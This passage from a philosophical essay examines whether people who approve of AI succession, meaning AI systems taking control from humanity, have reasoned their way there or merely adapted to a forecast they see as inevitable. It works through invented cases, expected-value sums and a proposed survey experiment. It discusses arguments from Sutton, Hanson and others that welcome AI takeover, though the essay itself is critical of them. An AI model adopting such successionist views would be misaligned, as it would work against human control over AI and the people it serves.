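Breakey gives the example of a woman in a society that makes it very hard for women to have careers. She may reasonably decide that she doesn't want one. But if she then concludes that a career would be wrong for all women, including her daughters, however much conditions improved, she has made the fox's mistake. She changed her desire because it made her unhappy in her own circumstances, and her daughters' circumstances may be different.

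He concludes that adapted preferences should count when people give or withhold consent to what happens to them, but that they are a poor basis for allocating opportunities to others. On this view, Lena can consent to live under AI rule, but her contentment is no reason to take a human-led future away from Marta. But the sisters can't have different futures, so Lena's consent could at most be one part of everyone's consent.

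### Serenity and grief

Elster opened his *Sour grapes* chapter with a prayer he credited to Alcoholics Anonymous. People who say it ask God for the serenity to accept what they can't change, the courage to change what they can, and the wisdom to know the difference. They don't ask to believe that what they can't change is good. An alcoholic can accept that he will never be able to drink safely without regarding alcoholism as a blessing, and he may find it easier to stay sober if he remembers the harm drinking did him.

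This kind of acceptance leaves room for grief. In a University of Chicago podcast, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes a climate change conference where an audience member stood up and said of humanity, "We will not be missed," and everybody laughed. Lear thinks people could find this funny only while they weren't thinking about the generous, beautiful and brilliant things humans have done. He thinks they were also enjoying a sense of justice, as if they were judging humanity and would escape the punishment themselves.

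Breakey thinks that people who heap scorn on something they can't have may still want it. If so, a successionist who expresses contempt for humans could still be attached to them.

Lear's alternative is mourning, in which people admit they have lost something and keep thinking about what it meant. He says we can mourn ideals as well as people. Freud had faced his own death partly by imagining that he was contributing to the steady progress of civilisation, and the First World War badly shook that belief. Someone who had hoped to contribute to a long human future, and now expects AI succession, has lost much the same consolation.

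According to the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's *Replies*, valuing something partly means being disposed to feel sad or distressed when it is damaged or destroyed. If that is right, Lena can't both go on valuing humanity and be perfectly cheerful about losing it. Strict Stoics would want less distress than Wallace expects.

### Being glad of what came of it

Suppose Lena met her husband at the AI company and they have a daughter. Without the race to build powerful AI, neither the company nor her daughter would exist. Like the young mother in Harman's example, Lena can't wish her daughter had never been born, so perhaps she has to be glad that the race began.

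In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book, Wallace (2016) argues that in one sense she does. He defines "all-in regret" as a preference that something in the past had been otherwise, strong enough that a person would change it if they could. Affirmation is a similar preference that it had not been otherwise, so nobody can hold both attitudes to the same thing at once. Wallace thinks that loving someone commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist, which he calls the "affirmation dynamic".

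But he denies that affirming something justifies it. Thomas Nagel's review of *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books gives the example of a friend who breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't wish your friend had kept the promise, but he still should have kept it. Lena may likewise be unable to regret the AI race and still think that the companies were reckless to start it.

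Wallace also sees no inconsistency in being glad of something in one's own life and choosing against it for others. He discusses deaf people who have built their lives around ways of communicating that hearing people don't share, and who may not wish they had been able to hear. He thinks they would be mistaken to refuse cochlear implants for their deaf children. Some deaf parents would strongly disagree with him about deafness, but his general point still holds, because a person can be glad of how her life went without having a reason to arrange the same for anyone else. Likewise, Lena's gladness about how the AI race began gives her no reason to want it to end in AI succession.

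The affirmation dynamic applies only to unconditional attachments. A man whose carelessness starts a fire can celebrate a firefighter's rescue of his children and still wish there had been no fire. Similarly, someone who praises how gently AI systems might care for a humanity that had lost control may still wish that humanity had kept it.

Other cases leave people torn. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his wife and children and moves to the South Seas, where he does the work that gives his life its meaning. Williams thought the painter's success justified the choice for him. Wallace thinks he should feel "deep ambivalence", because he can't simply wish he had stayed, but his family still have a complaint that his paintings don't remove. Anyone who benefited from AI succession while others lost out would be in a similar position.

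Wallace draws a bleak conclusion from this reasoning. If a distant ancestor of someone we love met her husband in a refugee camp, our love may commit us to affirming the war that put them there. Nagel finds this extravagant and suggests something like a statute of limitations, under which we take much of the past as given and affirm or regret only what follows from it. Neither view gives Lena grounds for calling the AI race good. Nagel's might let her love her daughter without taking any attitude to the race. Wallace's requires her to affirm it, but he accepts that people end up affirming things that were never worthy of it.

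### Reasons of the wrong kind

Suppose a rich successionist offers Lena a million pounds to approve of AI succession, and can reliably check whether she does. The offer gives her an excellent reason to want to approve, but she has learned nothing about AI succession.

Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. It causes trouble for theories on which a thing is good if it is fitting to desire it, since people can have reasons to desire almost anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains, rewards and penalties for desiring something don't show whether it is desirable. For example, if people who long for happiness are less likely to find it, they have a reason not to long for it, but happiness is no less desirable.

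Peace of mind, like the million pounds, is a benefit Lena gets from approving. She would get it from approving of anything she had dreaded and couldn't prevent. She would find it just as soothing to approve of an unstoppable asteroid that was about to destroy the Earth.

Philosophers disagree about how to separate the two kinds of reason, and the encyclopedia's supplement, *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, sets out several proposals. One is that an incentive is never a reason to desire a thing, only a reason to get oneself to desire it. Pascal's wager, for example, may give someone a reason to try to believe in God, but it isn't evidence that God exists. Another proposal compares fitting desires to legal moves in a game. A bribe might persuade a chess player to move his rook diagonally, but the move would still be illegal.

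The supplement also considers the idea that incentives don't count because they apply only to the people who have been offered them. On this proposal, something is good if everyone necessarily has reason to desire it. That easily deals with the million pounds, but an inevitable AI succession would affect everyone, and everyone who dreads it would feel better if they approved of it. The proposal therefore has to rely on the word "necessarily". If people could easily prevent AI succession, they would no longer need to approve of it for their peace of mind, but it would be exactly as good or bad as before, so the comfort of approving can't be what makes it good.

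Sutton could therefore cite inevitability as a good reason to embrace AI, if embracing it means coming to terms with it. To justify judging the outcome good, he needs his other arguments, about what is valuable in the universe.

A reason of the wrong kind can still be a good reason to act. If Lena were in despair, it might be sensible for her to seek comfort by coming to approve of the outcome, just as it might be sensible to take the money. Her mistake would be to forget why she had come to approve and tell Marta she had discovered that the outcome was good.

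### What a settled future should change

A woman of fifty learns that she will die within a year. She stops paying into her pension and sees more of her sister. She gives up hoping for grandchildren and starts hoping to be well enough for her son's wedding in June. She asks the hospice about pain relief, because some ways of dying are much worse than others and she can still influence how she dies. She doesn't conclude that dying at fifty-one is better than dying at eighty, and nobody would tell her that a mature person would think so.

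If Lena were certain of AI succession, she could respond in the same way. She could stop campaigning for a ban that had no chance of working and stop reading every new forecast. She could hope that people now alive would live out their lives safely, rather than that humans would always be in charge.

She would also still have much to work for, because some forms of AI succession would be much worse than others. AI systems might look after people or kill them, and if humans died out, their successors might be happy, miserable or unconscious. The laboratory employee in Teslo's essay already thinks this way.

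Coming to terms with AI rule can look like endorsing it. Lena might spend ten years trying to make AI rule kind, and celebrate when the kind version won. But she would be comparing it with worse forms of AI rule. She should still rank it against a human-led future as she did before, unless she has learned something new about one of them. The size of the gap between them shouldn't change either. If she used to think that losing a human-led future would be a catastrophe, learning that the loss is certain is no reason to call it a slight disappointment.

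### Should values be livable?

A successionist might reply that this makes values useless, because people need values they can live by, and judging an inevitable outcome to be bad can only make them miserable.

Breakey's paper gives a good version of this reply. He suggests that values, even objective ones, may be best understood as "meeting places" between a person's will and the world. Many children wish they could fly, but they grow out of it, and nobody lists flying among the basic human goods. If humans can't stay in charge for ever, any more than they can fly, perhaps it was equally childish to want them to.

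This is partly right, since it would be odd to grieve because humans won't be running the universe when the last star burns out. But people have governed themselves, well or badly, throughout history, so losing that would be more like going into exile than like never having had wings. Many exiles build good lives in a new country without deciding that their old home was worthless.

The reply is also weakest in the worst case, where AI succession would kill everyone. Adjusted values help the people who have to live with an outcome, but in this case they could comfort people only while they waited for it.

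If certainty were enough to change what is good, every certain outcome would change it. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. All her preferences will be satisfied, yet many people would refuse to be plugged into the machine.

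Zinke thinks we should sometimes change preferences to fit the facts. Her example is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. The teenager's parents should try to interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps introduce her to punk. Zinke tentatively suggests we should satisfy people's actual preferences where we can, and change them only where we can't. But the parents can follow this principle without telling their daughter there is nothing good about being able to sing.

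Breakey also suggests how we might find out whether self-government is more like flying or more like food. He says that people who are powerless in most of their lives often still want control, but become passive and resigned, and stop treating their own wishes as a reason for anyone to act. He takes this as a hint that everyone needs control over some parts of life. If people under AI rule became apathetic, this would suggest they had lost something they needed. If they thrived, perhaps people need to control only their own daily lives, and not the direction of the world. We can't learn which is true from a forecast that AI will take over.

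### When the outcome is only likely

Zinke's principle allows people to change their preferences when they can't satisfy them. But many people who have accepted AI succession think it is very likely, not certain, and giving up while it might still be avoided can mean losing the chance to prevent it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign to keep humans in charge would raise the chance of avoiding AI succession from 2% to 10%. Its members regard succession as a loss of 100 and running the campaign as a loss of 3, in the same units. Raising the chance by 8 percentage points is worth 0.08 × 100 = 8 to them, so they expect a net gain of 5 and should campaign even though they will probably fail.

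Now suppose they adapt and come to regard AI succession as a loss of only 10. The same improvement is then worth 0.8 to them. After subtracting the 3 they give up by campaigning, they expect minus 2.2, so they stop. The campaign would have been just as effective, and by their original values, stopping leaves them 5 worse off.

If they come to care less about AI succession, that can do as much damage as endorsing it, even though they still think of it as a loss. The campaign stops being worthwhile once they value that loss at less than 37.5, because 0.08 × 37.5 = 3.

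A defender of adaptation could object that this leaves out the campaigners' unhappiness. Suppose living in dread counts as a loss of 6. If they campaign, they have a 90% chance of losing 100, and they also lose 3 through campaigning and 6 through dread, for an expected loss of 99. If they adapt and give up, they have a 98% chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 98 by their original values, so adapting is slightly better.

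But they may be able to reduce the dread without caring less about the outcome. If they kept campaigning, halving the dread would bring the total to 96, and eliminating it would bring the total to 93. The Stoics aimed at something like this. As Breakey explains, they judged their success by whether they acted well, whatever the result, so a Stoic could work hard for a one-in-ten chance without dread.

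One person's decision to adapt can also affect other people's. Suppose the campaign consists of ten equal groups, and each costs 0.3 and adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success. If five groups adapt and leave, the chance falls from 10% to 6%. Newspapers correctly report that AI succession has become more likely. This persuades three more groups to adapt and leave, and the chance falls to 3.6%. The remaining two have as much reason to continue as before, because each still adds 0.8 points. If they leave too, they will be adapting to a forecast that worsened because the other groups adapted.

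If three of the ten groups left, the other seven might lose their reason to continue. Their efforts would be wasted if, for example, keeping control depended on a treaty that needed the support of at least eight groups.

People can also give up too late. If the campaign required a sacrifice of 3 but raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, its expected benefit would be 1, and its members should stop even though they still regarded AI succession as a loss of 100. So people can see that they have good reason to stop fighting without adapting their preferences.

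### The ladder

All these sums depend on an estimate of what effort can achieve, and people who want to stop trying have a motive to make that estimate low. *Overly convenient clusters*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Aesop's fox might have reached the grapes with a ladder or a hook. Once he had decided he didn't want them, he had no reason to look for either. Someone who has stopped wanting a human-led future is similarly unlikely to look for ways to keep it, and may take her failure to find any as confirmation that none exist.

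The post argues that people often reach a convenient conclusion by considering only the extreme possibilities. For example, someone who has pirated a great deal may say he would be ruined anyway if caught, so he might as well carry on, forgetting that each new offence increases his chance of being caught. In the comments, a man who negotiates business deals says that executives dismiss the worst outcomes with remarks like "If that happens, we'll be bankrupt anyway". They then overlook the more common deal that loses only a little money. Similarly, people who think AI will either be stopped completely or take over no matter what anyone does leave out cases where effort changes the date, terms or odds of a takeover.

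Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively. These decisions show that the companies had some choice about how fast they moved, but not that AI succession is avoidable.

Another reader of the LessWrong post, a negotiator, objected to the advice that we should either change a thing or accept it. He said that people often don't know whether they can change it, and that worry is an attempt to find out. The serenity prayer does ask for the wisdom to know what we can change and what we can't, but he had met people who used it as an excuse to give up. He would treat "I can't change this" as a claim that needs positive proof and should be challenged regularly.

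Taken literally, that asks too much, because nobody can prove that no effort would ever work. If the dying woman flew to a new clinic every month, she would waste the year she had. Hope can be convenient too, especially for campaigners whose friends and salaries come from the campaign. It seems more sensible to check harder when more is at stake, and when we would be relieved to hear that nothing can be done. Both apply to Lena, who would feel less guilty about her job if nobody could stop AI. Before she gives up, she could ask someone who still badly wants a human-led future what they would try next.

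## How to tell reasoned endorsement from adaptation

Lena could also be wrong about why she changed her mind, and Marta can't check directly. But Marta can ask her questions that someone who reasoned her way to approval would probably answer differently from someone who came to approve of the outcome because she expected it. Lena could ask herself the same questions. Any of them can mislead, because an adapted person may sincerely give the right answer and a careful thinker may give one that looks bad.

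### If we could stop it

Suppose a treaty would keep humans in charge permanently, every government would obey it, and it would cost each person about as much as a cup of coffee. Someone who thinks AI succession would be good should not want it signed. If Lena would want it signed, then either she never really approved of succession or she approved only because she saw no alternative.

A yes can have other explanations. Some people might think succession better and still want the treaty, because most of humanity wants it and they don't feel entitled to overrule everyone else. Others might welcome successors in a thousand years but not the ones today's companies would produce. So Marta should ask Lena separately which future would be better and which one she would choose on everybody's behalf. A no is also unreliable, because Lena has to guess how she would feel in a situation she doesn't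 believe in.

Marta could also ask how Lena would feel if succession became unlikely because chipmakers hit a physical limit and AI stopped improving. Someone who thinks a very good thing is slipping away ought to be disappointed, so relief would suggest that Lena's endorsement is an adaptation. An agreement between governments would be a worse example, because Lena might also be pleased that humans had cooperated so well.

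Even then, a loss of approval can be misleading. Tomas has wanted AI succession since he was twelve. If he learned that it was impossible, he might console himself by thinking it wouldn't have been so wonderful, which would be sour grapes in the other direction. His approval would fall with the forecast, even though the forecast wasn't why he approved in the first place.

### Which came first

If Lena approved of succession before she thought it inevitable, that belief can't have caused her approval. Something else irrelevant to whether succession is good may have caused it, as science fiction perhaps did for Tomas. If she approved afterwards, we have more reason to suspect adaptation, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Most people first think hard about care homes when a parent needs one, and they don't reason any worse for that. Similarly, a forecast may prompt someone to ask for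 the first time whether AI systems could matter morally, and she may reason well about it.

It helps to ask for a third date, when she first heard the argument she now relies on. If she approved in March and first heard the argument in June, it can't have convinced her, though it may be why she still approves.

People are bad at remembering what they used to think, so old letters and posts are better evidence than memory. Anyone who wants to check herself for adaptation could write down two numbers every few months, one for how likely she thinks AI succession is and one for how good she thinks it would be. If the second number keeps following the first and she has met no new arguments in between, she has reason to worry that she is adapting.

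### Any AI at all?

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have been fed up with the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. We can similarly ask successionists which AI systems they would be glad to see take over and which would horrify them.

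If Lena would welcome any AI at all, her approval has little to do with what the successors are like, and her forecast becomes a more plausible explanation of it. Many AI researchers think some features matter much more than others. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports how 525 of them rated various capacities as grounds for moral consideration. For valenced experience, meaning pleasant or unpleasant feelings, 41% said it contributes "a great deal". Only 14% said this of intelligence, and 31% said intelligence contributes nothing. Many people in the field would therefore disagree with a successionist who cares only that AI systems will be cleverer than us.

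Scott Alexander would hand the future only to an aligned AI. In *Against Against Handover*, he calls it "very bad" for AI systems to take over by killing people or trampling on their interests. He regards the state as a service provider and thinks that if robots can collect the rubbish better than we do, they might also legislate better.

The economist Robin Hanson is harder to classify. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AI systems are literally our descendants, as the general theory of Darwinian selection uses the word. He thinks descendants most deserve our indulgence if they inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread widely. An AI that had nothing in common with us or that killed our children would do badly by these criteria. But the last criterion favors an AI for being likely to spread, which comes close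 to approving of it because it will win.

Someone who is choosy about successors may still have adapted. Lena might insist on kind successors and then persuade herself that the ones on the way are kind. Kulveit warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had shown that the likely forms are good. So Marta should also ask how likely it is that the systems now being built by companies will lead to the successors Lena describes, and whether Lena's estimate rose when she gave up on a human-led future.

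Someone who would welcome any AI may also be consistent. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, founded a movement called effective accelerationism. According to Vox, he describes it as "having faith" in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. A person with that faith could approve of whichever system prevailed without having given up an earlier hope. I think this is a poor theory of value, but that doesn't make it an adaptive preference.

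### Crossing out the forecast

Another test is to write down somebody's reasons and cross out every sentence that only says succession will happen. Sutton's interview suits this test because he gives his forecast and his reasons one after the other.

Sutton's forecast has four steps: no government or consensus runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He adds that it could turn out well or badly, then asks how we should feel about it. All four steps get crossed out because they are reasons to expect succession and don't show that it would be good.

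His case doesn't rest on inevitability alone, because he gives several other reasons that concern the outcome or what it would replace. He says that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science. He also says that the universe is moving from things that replicate without being understood to things that somebody has designed, and he ranks this change with the appearance of stars, planets and life. And he thinks humanity's record is far from perfect. His reason about the universe is weaker than it sounds, since a change can be enormous and also bad.

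Sutton then says that we can regard AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, and that this "feels to me like a choice". That sounds more like advice about which attitude to adopt than a claim about what is good.

This test catches only careless people, because most of us know that "it's going to happen anyway" is a weak reason to call something good, so we offer better ones. Lena never mentions her forecast when friends ask why she changed her mind. If she has no reasons left after the crossing out, that is a clear bad sign, but we can learn much less from a page of good reasons about how she came to hold her view.

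### People with nothing to come to terms with

Marta could look for people who know the arguments, have no money or career in AI, and think we could easily prevent succession. They would have no involvement in AI to justify and no inevitable loss to accept. If many of them approved of succession anyway, we wouldn't need adaptation to explain why anyone does.

The nearest thing we have is general polling. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time, by how much they expected each to come true and how good or bad that would be. Negative scores meant people did not expect something or thought it bad. The statement that humans can no longer control AI scored +18% for expectation and −46% for value. The statement that AI destroys humanity scored −20% and −43%. On average, people leaned towards expecting a loss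 of control and disliked it about as much as the end of humanity.

This is far from a public that has come to approve of what it expects to happen. But we can learn little from it about how disinterested people would judge the arguments for succession, because the statements didn't mention happy or wise successors. Some people may also think succession is avoidable because they can't bear the thought of it, and all of them have human attachments. If informed outsiders agreed with Lena, her case would be much stronger, but their disagreement would be harder to interpret.

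### Ruth, Lena and Piotr

Ruth is a retired actuary who became an impartial utilitarian at nineteen, so she gives everyone's happiness equal weight, whoever or whatever they are. She has long thought that a universe full of happy machines would be better than one full of humans, and she thinks governments could stop AI succession quite easily. Lena took a job at an AI company, then gave up on a human-led future, and came to welcome succession two years later. Piotr is a translator who has lost most of his work to machines. He expects AI succession, no longer argues with anyone about it, and spends his evenings on his allotment, but he calls succession a terrible loss.

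| Question | Ruth | Lena | Piotr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you still want succession if we could cheaply prevent it? | Yes, if the successors would be happy | She says yes | No, and he doesn't want it now |
| Which came first, approval or belief in inevitability? | Approval; she has never thought it inevitable | Belief in inevitability | He has never approved |
| How would you feel if it became unlikely? | Sorry | She says sorry | Overjoyed |
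| Which successors would do? | Only those with very happy lives | Any that aren't cruel | None, though he would mind kind ones less |
| What are your reasons about? | Happiness | Human faults | What humans would lose |
| Do informed people with no stake agree? | Some utilitarians do | She hasn't asked | Probably most of them |

Ruth's approval can't be an adaptation to inevitability, because she doesn't think succession is inevitable. Her utilitarianism may still be false, and her approval gives little support to the succession that may actually be coming. Suppose she values a human-led future at 1, a future of happy AI systems at 4 and a future of unconscious machines at 0. If succession has a chance *p* of producing happy AI systems and otherwise produces unconscious machines, its expected value to her is 4*p*. She should prefer it to a human-led future only if *p* is above a quarter. If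 she puts *p* at a tenth, succession is worth 0.4 to her, and she should want the treaty signed.

Lena answers the treaty question almost exactly as Ruth does, and she means it. We know she is mistaken only because we invented her and decided that she would want humans to stay in charge if she thought they could. Marta doesn't know this, so she would have to rely on the dates in the diary and on Lena's answer about successors. She could press Lena on that answer. Lena complains that humans are cruel, but an empty universe would have no cruelty either, so Lena still has to say what would be good about the machines.

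Lena's approval came after both the job and the forecast, so Marta can't tell from the dates whether Lena adapted to ease her guilt about the job or to stop missing the future she had given up. Marta doesn't need to know, because neither cause has anything to do with whether succession would be good.

Piotr's case shows why Marta should first ask people whether they approve at all. If she mistook his calm for approval and then heard that he would sign the treaty at once, she might wrongly diagnose sour grapes. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, also distinguishes, among people who expect humans to lose their leading role in the world, between those who think this would be a good future and those who are only resigned to it.

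Piotr might still have adapted in part. Marta could ask what he would have given up five years ago for a given chance of preventing AI succession, and what he would give up now for the same chance. If he would have given up a year's income then but only a week's now, and he had learned nothing new about either future, he would have come to mind the loss less because he expected it.

Several suspicious answers may have the same source, and counting them separately would then overstate the evidence of adaptation. Suppose Marta starts with even odds that Lena has adapted, and that each suspicious answer is twice as likely from someone who has adapted as from someone who hasn't. Three independent answers would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If all three came from a single fact about Lena, such as a gloomy view of human nature, the odds would be only 2 to 1, or 67%.

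### Putting the questions to an opponent

*The Silent Consensus* firmly opposes succession and explains why at some length, so we can try the matching questions on it.

His opposition to succession doesn't seem to depend on confidence that anyone can stop it. He admits that it is hard to describe how humans could stay in control alongside machines far more intelligent than they are, but he rejects succession anyway. Apparently he would still oppose it if he became certain it would happen.

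We can't tell from the essay whether he valued human control before anything threatened it. It is fair to ask this of any opponent, because a threat can inflate the value people place on what it threatens. Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted restrictions they might still escape. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin suggests that when people have a chance of beating a restriction, it makes sense for their brains to make them want the restricted thing even more, so that they will fight for it. Someone who has never bothered to vote and now calls self-government sacred might wonder whether this has happened to him. But he may only have noticed late how much it mattered, as we allowed in Lena's defence.

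He seems unable to welcome rule by any AI, however wise and happy, since he objects even to a future in which kind machines make everyone rich. He says his neighbour's better judgement doesn't take away his standing as a citizen, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine's should. That principle suggests his objection is more than a reflex. Alexander would presumably answer that people can keep their rights and their own lives while something else governs. They disagree about whether taking part in government is valuable in itself or only as a means to good government, and they can argue about that without a forecast.

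Some of his reasons also need to be crossed out. He says that he couldn't look his baby son in the eye if he gave in, but this is about how he would feel about himself, and a successionist could say something similar about betraying the minds of the future. He also calls himself an "unapologetic human chauvinist", which states his loyalty without giving a reason for it. His arguments about citizenship and about the civilisation that humans built can stay, because they are about what we would lose.

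Disinterested people who agree with him are harder to find, because every human judge has some attachment to humanity. The reversal test can expose some of that attachment but can't remove it. Kulveit advises people to be suspicious of any way of settling their feelings about AI that conveniently makes them the hero, and defending humanity against the machines is a very heroic role. But this writer works for a company that builds AI, so his view isn't the most comfortable one to hold at work.

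### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The questions depend on people knowing themselves fairly well. An experiment that varied the forecast at random, as Kay and colleagues did with elections and tuition fees, would depend much less on self-knowledge.

Some members of the public would read that humans could easily prevent AI succession. Others would read that it had an even chance, that it was very likely but still preventable, or that it was certain. The researchers couldn't honestly present all four claims as fact, but they could give each group a forecaster's actual arguments and correct the impression afterwards. Those arguments must not bear on whether either future would be good. That rules out the first step of Sutton's argument, that humans have no consensus on how to run the world, because it reflects badly on humans. It would be better to use arguments about whether powerful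 AI will be cheap enough to build in secret or will need huge data centres that inspectors can count.

They would also need to check what people believed after reading. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll in which most Americans thought that AI would one day destroy humanity. Many participants would therefore already expect this before the study began, so a group that read nothing wouldn't be neutral.

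Everyone would then read and rate two versions of the same AI succession scenario. In both, AI systems make all the important decisions and people live comfortably under them, but the systems have happy lives in one version and feel nothing in the other. By comparing the ratings, the researchers could see whether approval depended on what the successors were like.

They should measure moral approval by asking whether this future would be better or worse than one that humans continued to direct, and acceptance by asking whether the participant could make peace with it. Small differences in wording can change the results. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) compared how glad people would be for others to have certain AI agents with how willing they would be to seek them out for themselves. In all 12 situations, people supported the agents for others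 more than they wanted them for themselves, by an average of 0.20 points. If a pollster asked only whether people were "okay with" AI succession, Piotr and Ruth might give the same answer.

The researchers would put the same questions to AI developers. They would assign the forecasts at random within each group, so they could see whether a forecast changed developers' approval more than the public's. A difference in average approval would be much harder to explain. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that people with more experience of AI are more accepting of its uses, so developers might approve more for reasons unrelated to guilt or inevitability. Programmers who know the technology but work in other industries would make a useful third group.

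Recruiting developers would be the hard part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in approval of 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), a study needs about 390 people for each forecast. To detect a difference of that size between the developers' shift and the public's, it needs about 780 from each group for each forecast. Even if the study tested only two forecasts on developers, "easily preventable" and "certain", it would need roughly 1,560 of them. In AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, a report on a survey of machine learning researchers, just over one in five of those invited answered. At that rate, the study would need to send well over 7,000 invitations. Like AI Impacts, it should keep its invitations vague and offer money, so that people's opinions about the questions don't affect whether they reply.

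A commenter on *Overly convenient clusters* quotes Elster's standard, from one of his later books, that an explanation becomes credible by "refuting the most plausible alternatives and generating novel facts". The results could refute some of the alternatives and provide some new facts.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Approval rises with the stated probability, though beliefs about the successors stay the same | Adaptation of values |
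| Approval rises, and people also come to think the successors will be kinder than the description says | Wishful thinking, or an inference from the forecast |
| Acceptance rises but approval doesn't | People come to terms with succession without calling it good, which counts against adaptation |
| Approval falls when succession is very likely and rises when it is certain | Resistance until the outcome seems settled, then adaptation |
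| Developers approve more than the public under every forecast, but both groups respond equally to the forecasts | Selection or experience, not a special pressure on builders |
| Developers respond more strongly than the public | Some support for Kulveit's view that pressure is greatest near the builders |
| Approval doesn't change, though people believed the forecasts | Evidence against quick adaptation |

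People could become more approving of AI succession without coming to prefer it to a human-led future, so the researchers should also report how many more people prefer it in the "certain" group than in the "easily preventable" group.

They should question everyone again after six months, since people may need time to adapt, though Lena took much longer, two years. If the forecasts had no effect on approval, Marta would have less reason to think that reading one had changed her sister's mind, but she would still have to explain the diary.
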